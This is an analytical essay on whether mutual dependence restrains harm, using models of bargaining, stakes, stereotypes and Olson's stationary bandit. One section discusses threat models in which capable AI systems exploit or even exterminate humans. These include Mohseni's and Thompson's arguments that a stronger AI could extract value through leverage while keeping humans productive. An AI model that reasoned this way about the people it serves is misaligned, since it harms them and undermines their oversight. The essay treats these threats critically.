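# Whether interdependence among agents reduces their incentives to harm one another

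## What the claim says and what would count against it

Agents are interdependent when what happens to one affects how well another does. The agents can be people, firms, states, organisms or machines. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century that interdependent agents have less reason to harm each other. Biologists, economists and international relations scholars have since built the idea into their own theories, and several writers have recently applied it to advanced AI systems.

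A company makes water pumps that need a seal only one workshop produces, and it owes that workshop $200,000 for the last delivery. It could refuse to pay. The workshop is small, a lawsuit would take two years, and the company could use the money in the meantime. But without the $200,000 the workshop may close, and the company couldn't ship pumps until somebody else learned to make the seal. If that took eight months, the company would probably lose far more than it saved.

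In its simplest form, the claim is that you lose something by harming someone you depend on. This is close to true by definition, because depending on someone means losing when they can no longer do their part. The stronger, contested claim is that this loss is usually large enough, and visible enough to the agent, to change what the agent does. In the pump case, an owner who plans to sell the company next month, or who wrongly believes that a second workshop makes the seal, may well cheat the supplier anyway.

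### The terms

Interdependence can be positive or negative. It is positive between a cinema and the café next door, which do well or badly together. It is negative between two stalls selling the same fruit on the same street, because each gains when the other has a bad day. Negative interdependence is a reason to do harm, which is easy to forget because everyday talk of people who "depend on each other" covers only the positive kind. Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024), in *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, link negative interdependence to scarcity, especially where neighbours compete for the same scarce resource. They also point out that the same relationship can be positive on one occasion and negative on another. Two footballers at one club, for example, want each other to play well in club matches but badly when their countries meet.

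An agent's stake in its partner, written *s*, is how much the agent gains or loses for each unit the partner gains or loses. If a sales manager's employer pays her a bonus of ten cents for every dollar of commission that one of her salesmen earns, her stake in him is 0.1. His stake in her may be zero, since stakes need not be mutual. Two agents have a shared fate when each has a strong positive stake in the other. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, give the example of two people who must work together for their livelihood, so that each one's well-being depends on the other doing well.

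Dependence is asymmetric when one side would lose much more than the other if the relation ended. In a town with one large employer, a worker who loses her job may have to sell her house and move, while the employer only has to fill a vacancy. Much of that difference comes from replaceability, which is how easily an agent can find another partner to supply the same thing. A household on an island with one plumber has more reason to stay on good terms with him than a household in a big city, which can easily find another. In Stewart and colleagues' account, an agent's stake in a partner grows as the partner becomes harder to replace, either because alternatives are scarce or because the two have built up a relationship that yields more than a new one would. The stake can also shrink, as it does among groups that share food to get through bad times when their members become more self-sufficient.

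Three further terms come from bargaining theory. The workshop's outside option is the best it could get by leaving the pump company, perhaps a lower price from another buyer. Its disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails, including any damage the company can do to it, such as the unpaid bill. Its no-interaction baseline is how well it would be doing if the two firms had never met. It could be doing quite well if it would never have borrowed money for machines that make only this one seal. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that the baseline and the disagreement point must be kept separate. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, so a deal can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker one worse off than if it had never met the stronger.

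### Three kinds of harm

Destructive harm removes a partner or ruins its ability to produce, as when the workshop is forced to close. Exploitation takes value from a partner, by force or through its lack of alternatives, while keeping it productive. The pump company would be exploiting the workshop if, knowing that nobody else bought these seals, it always paid ninety days late and cut the price until the owner earned barely enough to stay open. Third-party harm is harm that interdependent agents do together to someone outside their relationship. If the two firms find a dangerous fault in the seal and agree to keep quiet about it, they endanger their customers while treating each other well.

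The company's need for seals gives it good reason to keep the workshop open but little reason to pay it on time. Stewart and colleagues explain the general principle in evolutionary terms. An interdependent agent benefits when its partner can keep behaving usefully, which may depend on the partner's survival or short-term state but not on its reproductive success. An agent can therefore have a large stake in its partner's continued output and almost none in how the partner's life goes.

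Evidence about one kind of harm therefore often has no bearing on another. A century without war between two trading states does not show whether one of them buys the other's copper on fair terms. A moneylender who holds a labourer in debt bondage, but feeds him so that he can work, is consistent with the claim that dependence restrains killing, and is roughly what we would expect when a strong party has a use for a weak one. If the members of a price-fixing cartel keep their promises to each other, that supports the idea that a shared interest restrains harm within a relation, even though the cartel harms its customers. Stewart and colleagues add that a shared fate within a group often sharpens competition between groups, so outsiders may be worse off when their rivals become more interdependent.

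### Four ways dependence could restrain an agent

The simplest reason for restraint is the loss of future benefits. If the company ruins the workshop, it stops getting seals, even if the workshop does nothing in response and never learns who ruined it. In the same way, a farmer who slaughters a dairy cow loses its milk. How strongly this restrains the company depends on how much it cares about next year and how soon it could find another source.

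Retaliation requires someone to act. The workshop can halt deliveries or go to court, and either would be a sanction, a loss that someone inflicts on an agent because it harmed or cheated a partner. The partner has to notice the harm, survive it and have the means to retaliate, so retaliation deters cheating better than it deters an attack that would destroy the partner. Some retaliation also has little to do with mutual need. Two hostile states that don't trade may leave each other alone because each can bomb the other. Mohseni uses "leverage" for the power to make a stronger party hold back, which comes from the stronger party's dependence on what the weaker supplies and from the costs the weaker can impose if bargaining fails. Peace that rests on threats alone is therefore poor evidence that mutual need keeps the peace.

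Losses can also spread through the wider economy and return to the agent that caused them. If the workshop fails, its other customers run short of parts, its bank becomes wary of lending to small firms in the district, and other suppliers who hear the story start asking the pump company for cash in advance. Stewart and colleagues distinguish feedback that reaches the harmful agent through the partner's own later conduct, through other people, and through a shared environment. In the last two cases, though, the agent rarely bears more than a small part of the loss. Their example is a parked motorist who leaves the engine running and keeps all of the comfort while sharing the dirty air with everybody else.

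Finally, the company's buyer may have dealt with the workshop's owner for ten years and not want to ruin her. This concern changes the buyer's aims, so it is not an incentive. Lost benefits, retaliation and wider losses are incentives because they change what an agent stands to lose by doing harm while its aims stay the same. Psychologists describe such concern with the welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight a person gives to another's welfare relative to their own. Wu and colleagues treat it as a psychological mechanism that interdependence drives, with a greater stake producing a higher ratio. Their condition for when a person will help has the same form whether it uses the stake or the ratio, so as long as the dependence lasts, an observer can hardly tell a partner who cares from one who is acting out of self-interest. The difference shows when the dependence ends, because the self-interested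 partner then has nothing left to lose by doing harm.

### Commerce, peace and AI

Montesquieu, in *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce* (2024 translation), a book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), held that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace because two nations that trade become "reciprocally dependent", one having an interest in buying and the other in selling. On this account, the prospect of losing future benefits discourages war. He also credited commerce with making European morals less ferocious by spreading knowledge of how other peoples live, which is closer to a change in how much people care about one another. But he thought commerce unites nations without uniting individuals, and that in countries where the commercial spirit rules, people do even the smallest kindness for money. Historians call the idea that commerce promotes peace *doux commerce*,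 or gentle commerce, and Ypi (2014), in *Commerce and colonialism in Kant's philosophy of history*, places the early Kant well within this tradition. Immanuel Kant, in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), thought the spirit of commerce was incompatible with war and would prevail in every state sooner or later. States would then promote peace "without any moral urge", because the power of money is perhaps the most dependable power they have. Kant's version therefore relies only on incentives, and he conceded that it was not certain enough to predict the future from. The English writer Norman Angell revived the argument a few years before the First World War.

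The recent version puts an AI system in the place of one of the trading nations. The hope is that if AI systems rely on human labour, institutions and infrastructure, humans and AI will need each other and the relationship will stay good for both. Mohseni, who argues against this hope, collects statements of it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in 2022 that people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power, and the economics writer Noah Smith argues that a limited supply of AI could leave well-paid work for most humans even if AI did every task better. Smith allows that if energy can be turned into computing, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable. Others would create the dependence on purpose, by giving AI systems rights to hold property and make contracts. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers a harder case, a system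 far stronger than humans that gives no weight to their welfare and can trade with them or steal from them. Even when humans cannot escape it, a patient system takes only some of what they make, because it has an encompassing interest in their output, like a ruler who takes a share of what subjects produce over time. This argument gives the system a reason not to destroy humans but offers them little protection against exploitation, and Thompson grants that human welfare gets worse with each weakening of the human position. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), dependence is not enough by itself either. It favours AI behaviour that benefits people when people preferentially restore aligned systems after failures, and growing AI autonomy weakens that effect.

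### What would count against the claim

The essay in which Kant called commerce incompatible with war also describes apparent evidence against that claim. Kant wrote that the commercial states of Europe counted the inhabitants of the lands they reached as nothing, and that in India they brought in foreign soldiers under the pretence of trade, oppressed the population and stirred up wars among the local states. Ypi traces how Kant, who had praised the commercial spirit in 1784, became sceptical of both commerce and colonialism. The conduct Kant described refutes the idea that trading states treat everyone they trade with well. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that mutual dependence restrains destruction, unless the Europeans stood to lose heavily by ruining these people. Kant thought the abuses brought the Europeans no profit. If he was right, this is a problem for any theory in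 which the strong weigh losses against gains, because the Europeans kept doing harm without gaining from it.

Evidence would count against the claim if agents who knew they had a large positive stake in a partner harmed that partner as often as similar agents with little or no stake. A single betrayal is not enough, since an agent can lose something real by harming a partner and still gain more than it loses. The agents also have to know their stake, and Stewart and colleagues argue that people often misjudge it, for instance through "win–win denial", the tendency to mistake another's gain for one's own loss. That is plausible, but the claim becomes impossible to refute if every failure is put down to misperception. A fair test therefore has to measure the stake separately from the conduct it is supposed to explain.

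If the claim is right, harm should also become more likely as dependence falls. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all humans, describes this happening between states. Automated mines, farms and factories make each country more self-sufficient, so trade becomes less effective as a tool of diplomacy and countries prepare more for war. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it suggests checking whether conflict becomes more likely as countries grow more self-sufficient.

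No single kind of evidence provides the whole comparison. A formal model can show exactly which assumptions lead to restraint, but not how often those assumptions hold. Biological partnerships that have lasted for millions of years show that mutual need can limit harm without anyone planning it. But natural selection does not involve deciding whether to harm a partner, and where the partners are kin, relatedness may explain restraint that is credited to their stake in each other. In experiments with people, researchers can assign the stake at random to test whether it changes behaviour, though usually with small sums, among strangers, and within an hour or so.

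Historical and statistical studies cover cases where lives are at stake, but no experimenter sets the stakes. States often trade because they are already at peace, so if trade and peace are correlated, either could be causing the other. The same doubt applies to friendly neighbours who do business together. AI agents are in one way the easiest subjects, because an experimenter can run the same agent many times and change only how much it needs its partner. It is much less clear what such a trial shows about future systems, because present systems learned from human writing, which is full of advice about cooperation, and still need people for chips, electricity and permission to run. If they behave well under those conditions, it is hard to say whether they would continue to do so if those conditions changed.

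## When harming a partner costs more than it gains

### The stake condition

Suppose an agent can gain *g* by doing damage *d* to a partner in whom it has a stake *s*. The agent loses *s* for every unit the partner loses, so the damage eventually costs it *s* × *d*, and harm pays when

*g* > *s* × *d*.

Suppose an agent gains 3 by doing 10 in damage to its partner. With a stake of 0.2 in the partner, the agent loses 2 through the damage and ends up 1 better off. With a stake of 0.4, it loses 4 and ends up 1 worse off. The gain and the loss are equal at a stake of 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3, so the agent benefits from the harm only if its stake is below 0.3.

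The agent with a stake of 0.2 depends on its partner enough that it would give up as much as 2 to stop a stranger from doing the same damage. It does the damage itself because it then gets the 3. Stewart and colleagues call this interdependent selfishness, and it is always possible when the stake is positive but small compared with the gain from the harm.

The stake needed to deter harm depends on how wasteful the harm is. A man who breaks into his business partner's van, costs her $1,000 and takes tools worth $50 gains five cents for each dollar she loses, so a stake of 0.1 should be enough to deter him. If he moves $1,000 from her account to his own, he gains a dollar for every dollar she loses, so a stake below 1 would not deter him. Stakes of 1 or more are probably rare, though Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, suggests that individuals past reproductive age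 may sometimes have a greater stake in another than in themselves. A smaller stake can protect a partner from wasteful damage but still leave her open to theft, or to a hard bargain over the gains from working together.

The pump company's unpaid bill could be either sort of harm. If the workshop survives, it loses $200,000 and the company gains the same amount. If the workshop closes, its owner also loses years of income while the company gains nothing extra, so a much smaller stake in the workshop would be enough to give the company a reason to pay.

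Researchers also disagree about what to count in *s*. Stewart and colleagues include everything that eventually comes back to the agent, so a partner's later revenge is part of the stake. Others count only what the agent would lose from its partner doing badly even if nobody responded. Under this narrower definition, which is used here, the expected loss from any sanction has to be added to *s* × *d*. The agent with a stake of 0.2 has a net gain of 1, so a sanction with an expected loss above 1 would deter it. Adding sanctions under the broad definition would count them twice.

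### Help, selfishness and spite

The stake condition is modelled on Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton worked out that natural selection favours an animal that helps a relative at its own expense if *r* × *B* > *C*. Here *C* is the helper's loss in reproductive success, *B* is the recipient's gain, and *r* is their relatedness, which is how much greater their chance of sharing a given gene variant is than that of two random members of the population. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so selection favours giving up three offspring if that lets a sibling raise more than six extra.

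In 2005, Gilbert Roberts replaced relatedness with the stake, *s*, so that helping is favoured when *s* × *b* > *c*. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021), which Roberts co-wrote, describes his formula as a generalisation of Hamilton's rule to non-genetic interests. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) draws on Roberts and others to define fitness interdependence as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes. Relatedness is one source of this interdependence, but soldiers in the same unit or a couple with children can be interdependent without being kin.

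The analogy has limits. A stake, unlike relatedness, can change within a week. Barclay and colleagues give the example of someone about to leave a group, who expects little more from its members. Hamilton's rule concerns reproductive success over generations, but Stewart and colleagues also apply the stake to people's choices, where the gains can be money or well-being.

Stewart and colleagues sort actions into four types by whether the actor and the partner gain or lose. The table applies their conditions to actions that affect the actor by 3 and the partner by 10.

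| Type of action | Actor | Partner | Pays when the stake is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependent mutualism | gains 3 | gains 10 | above −0.3 |
| Interdependent altruism | loses 3 | gains 10 | above 0.3 |
| Interdependent selfishness | gains 3 | loses 10 | below 0.3 |
| Interdependent spite | loses 3 | loses 10 | below −0.3 |

Mutualism can benefit even rivals. A fruit seller might put up a sign that brings customers to the whole street, including a competing stall, because his extra sales outweigh what he loses to the competitor. Spite is the opposite, where an agent makes a sacrifice to hurt someone because it expects to benefit from that person's loss. Stewart and colleagues show how their case of the idling motorists could turn spiteful. Protesters who suffer from the fumes go to some expense to punish the motorists, who come to see them as enemies, and some drivers pay several thousand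 dollars to modify a diesel engine so that it gives off more smoke, a practice known as "rolling coal".

A selfish agent would keep its gain even if the partner escaped the damage, but a spiteful agent would have taken a loss for nothing, so the two stop harming at different stakes. With the numbers in the table, spite stops being worthwhile once the stake rises to −0.3, while the two sides are still rivals. Selfish harm remains worthwhile until the stake reaches 0.3. An agent whose stake lies between those values won't accept a loss to hurt or help its partner, but it will hurt the partner for a gain. Turning enemies into strangers, or into people who benefit somewhat from each other, could therefore end the spite and leave all of the selfish harm. Stewart and colleagues also expect selfish conflict to be harder to resolve, because someone has to be persuaded to give up a benefit now for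 the sake of later consequences.

### Where a stake comes from

An agent can have a stake in a partner that is unaware of the agent's existence. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, gives the example of a tree that grows leaves to feed itself and happens to shade the organisms underneath. Those organisms benefit if the tree survives, whether or not it responds to anything they do. Mates, in-laws who care for the same children, and members of a group that is safer when larger can also have stakes in each other. Barclay's model deals with another source of stakes, repeated exchange.

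Two organisms play a Prisoner's Dilemma over many rounds. In each round, either one can give up *c* to provide the other with a larger benefit *b*. Both do well if both help, but in any single round each does better by accepting help and giving none. Barclay assumes that each cooperates as long as the other does. After each round, the pair plays another with probability *w*, so they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, counting the present one. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.8, the partner is worth *b* − *c* = 2 a round for an average of five rounds, or 10 in all.

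Now the partner is in danger of dropping out, perhaps through injury, emigration or bankruptcy. By paying a one-time cost *a*, the agent can raise the partner's chance of staying available from *w* to *w* + Δ*w*. If the partner drops out anyway, the agent has a chance *f* of finding an equally good replacement. Nobody will ever know about the help, so the agent can't earn gratitude or a good name from it. Such help pays when

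(1 − *f*) × Δ*w*/(1 − *w*) × (*b* − *c*) > *a*.

Let Δ*w* be 0.1 and *a* be 0.4. An agent that does nothing has a 0.8 chance of keeping a partner worth 10 and a 0.2 chance of needing a replacement, which it finds with probability *f*. Its expected payoff is 8 + 2*f*. If it helps, it has a 0.9 chance of keeping the partner and a 0.1 chance of needing a replacement, so its expected payoff is 9 + *f*, minus the 0.4 it gives up to help. Helping therefore raises the expected payoff by 1 − *f* before the 0.4 is subtracted, and leaves the agent better off only when *f* is below 0.6. The net gain is 0.6 if the agent can never find a replacement, and it becomes a loss of 0.4 if the agent is certain to find one.

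The length of the relationship also matters. If *w* were 0.5, the partner would be worth only 4, and the same help would bring in 0.4 × (1 − *f*), which can't exceed the cost of 0.4 even when no replacement is available.

The result changes when the partner and the possible replacement are both watching. They may treat a failure to help as a refusal to cooperate, and stop cooperating with the agent for good. The chance of this is *k* (Barclay uses *d*, but here *d* stands for damage). If *k* is 1, an agent that doesn't help gets nothing from either of them, so help is worth 9 + *f* before its cost. Easy replacement now makes help more valuable, because the agent is more likely to need the replacement and so has more to lose by making a bad impression. At *f* = 0.8, the agent helps only when it is watched.

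This reversal depends on how harshly others judge. In Barclay's model, easier replacement of partners increases the value of observed help only if *k* is greater than Δ*w*/(1 − *w*), which is 0.5 here. If onlookers seldom care whether the agent helped, easier replacement makes the agent less willing to help even when they are watching. Being watched never reduces help in the model, though.

Barclay worries that when partners are easy to replace, agents may cooperate only superficially, being generous in public but switching partners when the current one is in serious trouble. He connects this with the "Banker's Paradox", the problem that those who most need help are the worst credit risks. Where partners are easy to replace, public generosity is therefore poor evidence that an agent has a stake in a partner's welfare, and help that is discovered only by accident is much better evidence.

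Barclay's model covers helping a partner but not harming one, so any conclusion about harm is an inference, though the arithmetic carries over easily. Suppose the agent can secretly take something worth 0.4, and this lowers the partner's chance of staying available from 0.8 to 0.7. The agent expects to lose 1 − *f* as a result, so the theft is worthwhile once *f* is above 0.6, the same point at which secret help stopped being worthwhile. This loss also has the form *s* × *d*, where the damage *d* is the 0.1 reduction in the partner's chance of staying available, and the stake *s* is 10 × (1 − *f*), the agent's expected loss if the partner is gone altogether.

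Harm is probably less attractive than the simple calculation implies, for three reasons. A victim can fight back, and has more cause to do so than a partner who merely goes unhelped. Onlookers probably judge an attack more harshly than a failure to help, which would make *k* larger. Secret harm may also not stay entirely secret. Barclay suggests that third parties might judge an agent by the condition of its partners, and if they do, an agent whose partners keep getting hurt will find it harder to replace them.

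But the model also leaves out a reason for harm, because in its main version all cooperative partners are equally good. Barclay points out that an agent with a poor partner might even gain from that partner's demise if it made switching easier. Suppose the present partner is worth 10, a better one would be worth 15, and the agent has a 0.8 chance of getting the better one if the present one disappears. The agent would lose 10 and could expect to gain 12, so its stake in the present partner is −2, even if that partner is perfectly cooperative. An agent that can leave has no need to do harm, but a person bound by a contract or a marriage may not be able to leave. Pleasant and Barclay's experiments fit the model's account of replacement, but they also concern help rather than harm, since they offered people the chance to help a partner anonymously.

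### Losses spread over many people

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has one partner. If the *n* members of a group share a loss *L* equally, each bears *L*/*n*, including the one who caused it.

Suppose 50 households fish in one lake, and a household that uses a finer net catches extra fish worth 3 but does 100 worth of damage to the shared stock. The household bears 100 ÷ 50, or 2, of that damage, so it ends up 1 better off, while the other 49 are 98 worse off between them. If all 50 use finer nets, each gains 3 and loses 100. In terms of the stake condition, each household has a stake of only 0.02 in what happens to the group. With 33 households or fewer, a household would lose by using the finer net, because its share of the damage would be more than 3.

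The others could fine the household. It comes out only 1 ahead, so even a small fine would deter it, provided someone collects it. But a neighbour who spends 3 to prevent damage of 100 saves only 2 for himself, so he would lose 1 by policing the lake, just as the first household would by sparing it. That is one reason to expect large groups to need paid wardens, courts or some other arrangement that rewards enforcement. Aktipis argues more generally that as cooperation grows in scale, it needs increasingly sophisticated and resource-intensive ways of suppressing cheats, even when the members are genetically identical, like the cells of a body.

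A larger group doesn't always weaken restraint. If one household owned 40 per cent of the fishing rights, it would bear 40 of the 100 lost and would not use the finer net. Sometimes the total loss also grows with the group. If a fire burns down a village of 50 houses, the person who started it loses a house, just as they would in a village of five. Dividing by *n* matters only when more people share the same total loss, as they often do with pollution of a large lake or theft from a common fund.

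### When agents misjudge their stake

An agent acts on the stake it believes it has. In the earlier example, with a gain of 3 and damage of 10, an agent whose true stake is 0.4 but who believes it is 0.2 expects to come out 1 ahead, so it does the harm and ends up 1 behind. If the true stake is 0.2 and the agent believes it is 0.4, it holds back from harm that would have left it 1 ahead. An agent can also misjudge the damage. If it knows its stake is 0.4 but expects to do damage of 5 when the actual damage is 10, it again expects to come out 1 ahead and ends up 1 behind.

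Mistakes of this kind should be common, because stakes are hard to observe. According to *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans*, nobody can know for certain how interdependent they are with someone else, so people rely on cues. Wu and colleagues list group membership, whether the other person has made a sacrifice to help, and expressions of emotion such as anger or gratitude. Barclay and colleagues explain why such a sacrifice can be a reliable cue. It is worthwhile for someone who values the recipient and intends to repay their trust but, in the right conditions, not for someone who plans to betray that trust.

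A mistaken belief can also become true because people act on it. Stewart and colleagues describe two players who both follow Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. If each mistakenly expects the other to defect in the first round, both defect, and they keep defecting for many rounds. Each is then right to think that the other is bad for them, but only because of their initial mistake.

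Stewart and colleagues' own model is about stereotypes. A person faces a group in which some members are good for her and others are bad, and she can't tell at first which are which. She can treat everyone according to her view of the group, or assess people one at a time and sometimes misjudge them.

Suppose the group has 100 members, and she has a stake of 0.4 in 80 of them and −0.4 in the other 20. She wrongly believes her stake is positive in only 30, which would make her average stake 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.4, or −0.16. If she loses 1 by doing damage of 10, she gains from an attack whenever her stake in the victim is below −0.1, so she attacks everyone. Her true average stake is 0.24, so she loses 3.4 per attack on average, 1 from making the attack and 2.4 through the harm to the victim.

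Now she assesses them individually and is right three times out of four. She recognises 15 of the 20 who are bad for her, but she also mistakenly suspects 20 of the 80 who are good for her. Her average stake in these 35 people is slightly positive, about 0.06, so attacking even the people she suspects would lose her money, and the reason for the whole conflict is gone.

Stewart and colleagues conclude that individual assessment is guaranteed to end such a conflict if the original misperception was large enough. Their inequalities don't quite support a guarantee. If her stake in the 20 bad members were −0.8 and everything else stayed the same, including the size of her misperception, her average stake in the 35 suspects would be about −0.11. That is below −0.1, so she would still gain by attacking them. The conflict is certain to end only if the harm she would suffer from losing a misjudged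 friend is also large enough compared with what she gains by hurting a real enemy.

The model also shows only that the attacks would no longer leave her better off, not that she would stop. If she still believed that 70 of the 100 were against her, she would trust most of her suspicions and attack the suspects. To stop, she would have to notice that she was losing more from the attacks than she gained, or hear the true numbers from someone she believed. Assessing people also takes time and effort, so Stewart and colleagues suggest that institutions could take on some of the burden, as they do when they check a taxi driver's identity or a job applicant's criminal record.

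Better information would probably prevent some harm. In the modelling study *Adaptations to infer fitness interdependence promote the evolution of cooperation*, the ability to infer interdependence lets individuals act in their own best interests and could raise cooperation in a population. Better information won't help when the stake really is low. A pump company that wrongly thinks only one workshop can make its seal has good reason to treat that workshop well, but much less reason once it learns of a second. People can also overestimate their stakes in a group. Aktipis and colleagues suspect that false signs of shared fate, such as calling strangers brothers or putting them through extreme rituals together, may lead some people to die for a group in a suicide bombing. In that case, the mistake protects the other members of the group, but outsiders are killed.

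## Why a partner who is needed can still be exploited

Two agents who have good reason not to ruin each other still have to settle who gets what they produce together. Suppose the pump company and the workshop can earn $100,000 a year together, and each would earn only $20,000 if they had never met. Any price for the seals that leaves each with more than $20,000 makes both better off for having met, whether the workshop ends up with $79,000 or $21,000.

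### Splitting 100 units

The mathematician John Nash worked out which deal two equally skilled bargainers should expect to reach. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, list the four requirements he started from. The result must not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains. It must not pass up a deal that would be better for both. Removing options that the two would not have chosen anyway must not change it, and two sides in identical positions must get the same. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proved that only one rule does all this, which is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. If the company gets *x* and the workshop gets *y*, and their disagreement points are *d*₁ and *d*₂, they settle on the split that maximises

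(*x* − *d*₁) × (*y* − *d*₂).

With both disagreement points at 20, an even split of 100 gives each side a gain of 30, and the product of the gains is 900. A split of 60 to 40 gives gains of 40 and 20, whose product is 800, and the product keeps falling as the split becomes more uneven. When the two bargain over money, their gains are equal, so each side receives its own disagreement point plus half of what remains after subtracting both disagreement points from 100.

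In that paper Nash assumed that neither side could affect the other without its consent, which rules out threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include them. Suppose the company gets a new owner who could wreck the workshop's business by spreading a false story about its seals. The attack would cost the company 10 and the workshop 90, so if talks fail the company ends up with 10 and the workshop with −70. Agreement is now worth 160 more than disagreement, and each side gets 80 of that, which leaves the company with 90 and the workshop with 10.

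| Situation | Company if talks fail | Workshop if talks fail | Company's share | Workshop's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can hurt the other | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| The workshop has another buyer | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| The company can attack | 10 | −70 | 90 | 10 |
| Each can attack the other | −80 | −80 | 50 | 50 |

The workshop accepts 10 because the alternative is −70, although it would have had 20 if it had never met the company. Mohseni's argument about AI rests on this gap between the disagreement point (−70) and the no-interaction baseline (20). The company still needs the workshop. It would now lose 80 if the talks failed, up from 30 before, so by that measure it depends on the workshop more than it did when it treated the workshop fairly.

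The size of the shift depends on how much more the attack would hurt the victim than the attacker. Here the difference is 80, and half of it, 40, moves from the workshop to the company. If the difference is above 60, the workshop does worse than its baseline. An attack that would hurt both sides equally causes no shift. The gains are divided evenly because Nash assumed equal bargaining skill. Later versions of the theory, including the one Mohseni uses, let one side take a larger share. If the company took three-quarters of the 160, the workshop would accept a deal that left it with a loss of 30.

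Once talks have failed, however, the attack costs the company 10 and gains it nothing, so a workshop that realised this might refuse to pay. Nash's theory avoids this problem by assuming that the players can commit irrevocably to their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two sides deal with each other repeatedly. If so, a long relationship discourages destruction by raising each side's stake in the other, but it can also make a threat more believable.

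### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson reached a similar view without bargaining theory. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. He defined power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence rises the more B wants what A controls, and falls the more easily B can get it elsewhere. Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, so it makes little sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom.

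Emerson gives the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. B wants to play as much as before and is just as good at it, but A now has somebody else to play with, so Emerson expects A gradually to start getting his way.

The workshop's position can worsen in the same way without anyone threatening it, if the company finds a second supplier. The company may still want the workshop's seals and still lose something if the workshop closes. The company's need for the workshop protects the workshop from ruin, but the price the workshop gets depends on how that need compares with its own need for the company, a distinction the word "interdependence" obscures.

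Two parties that depend on each other equally may still have great power over each other. Emerson's example of very high mutual dependence was Leopold and Loeb, two students in Chicago who together murdered a fourteen-year-old boy in 1924. He also noted that someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crimes he would otherwise resist. Such dependence can therefore harm people outside the relationship.

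The weaker side may also stop objecting. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for changing one's values so that a powerful partner's demands hurt less, and he thought it might explain the submissiveness he saw in members of low castes. This change makes the relationship calmer but leaves the weaker side open to further demands, so silence is weak evidence that a dependent partner is doing well.

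Emerson's idea of dependence is broader than the one used here. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down his shop depends on the gang in Emerson's sense, because the gang controls something he wants. But he would lose nothing if the gang vanished, while the gang would lose his payments if he went out of business. In the narrower sense, then, the gang depends on him and not the reverse.

### The stationary bandit

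The economist Mancur Olson thought that most governments began as gangs in roughly this position. He took the idea from an account of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s (Olson 1993, *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*). The warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, but Feng also used his army to suppress roving bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

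A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. People who expect this produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking part of what people produce each year. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1998, first published 1996) add that he benefits from making clear in advance how much he will take. He also has reason to forbid the murder or maiming of his subjects, since they pay him taxes. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

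How much would such a ruler take? Suppose his subjects would produce 100 if they could keep all of it, and that they produce less as he taxes more, so that at a tax rate *t* they produce 100 × (1 − *t*). His revenue is then

100 × *t* × (1 − *t*).

Raising the rate, *t*, brings in a larger share of a smaller output. The slope of this revenue curve is 100 × (1 − 2*t*), which is positive when *t* is below one half and negative when it is above, so revenue is highest at a rate of 50 per cent.

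| Tax rate | Output | Revenue | Left to subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 94.7 | 5 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |

If keeping order costs 5, subjects who could choose their own tax would pay 5.3 per cent, just enough to cover the cost, and keep about 90. The ruler instead sets the rate at 50 per cent, spends 5 on order and keeps 20 for himself. His subjects end up with about 65 less than under their own tax, far more than he gains, because most of the loss is output that nobody produces. They are probably still better off than they were among roving bandits, when they might have produced 10 and lost most of it. Olson doubted that a large population could do better by agreement, since no one had ever found a large society that set up a peaceful order that way.

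The ruler's encompassing interest also limits what he will build. He receives half of any extra income, so he pays for roads and harbours only as long as each extra unit he spends raises output by at least 2. A road that cost 10 and raised output by 15 would benefit the country, but the ruler would get back only 7.5, so he would not build it.

Rulers tax less when they have a larger stake in the country's income. Suppose a group governs instead of a single ruler, and its members also earn a third of the country's income through their own work. Any tax that discourages production now lowers their earnings too, and the rate that suits them best falls to 25 per cent. If they earned half of all income, they would do best to tax only enough to cover the cost of keeping order. Olson used similar reasoning to argue that a self-interested majority takes less than a self-interested dictator, though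 he warned that small parties and lobbies have too narrow an interest to show much restraint.

### When the ruler expects to lose power

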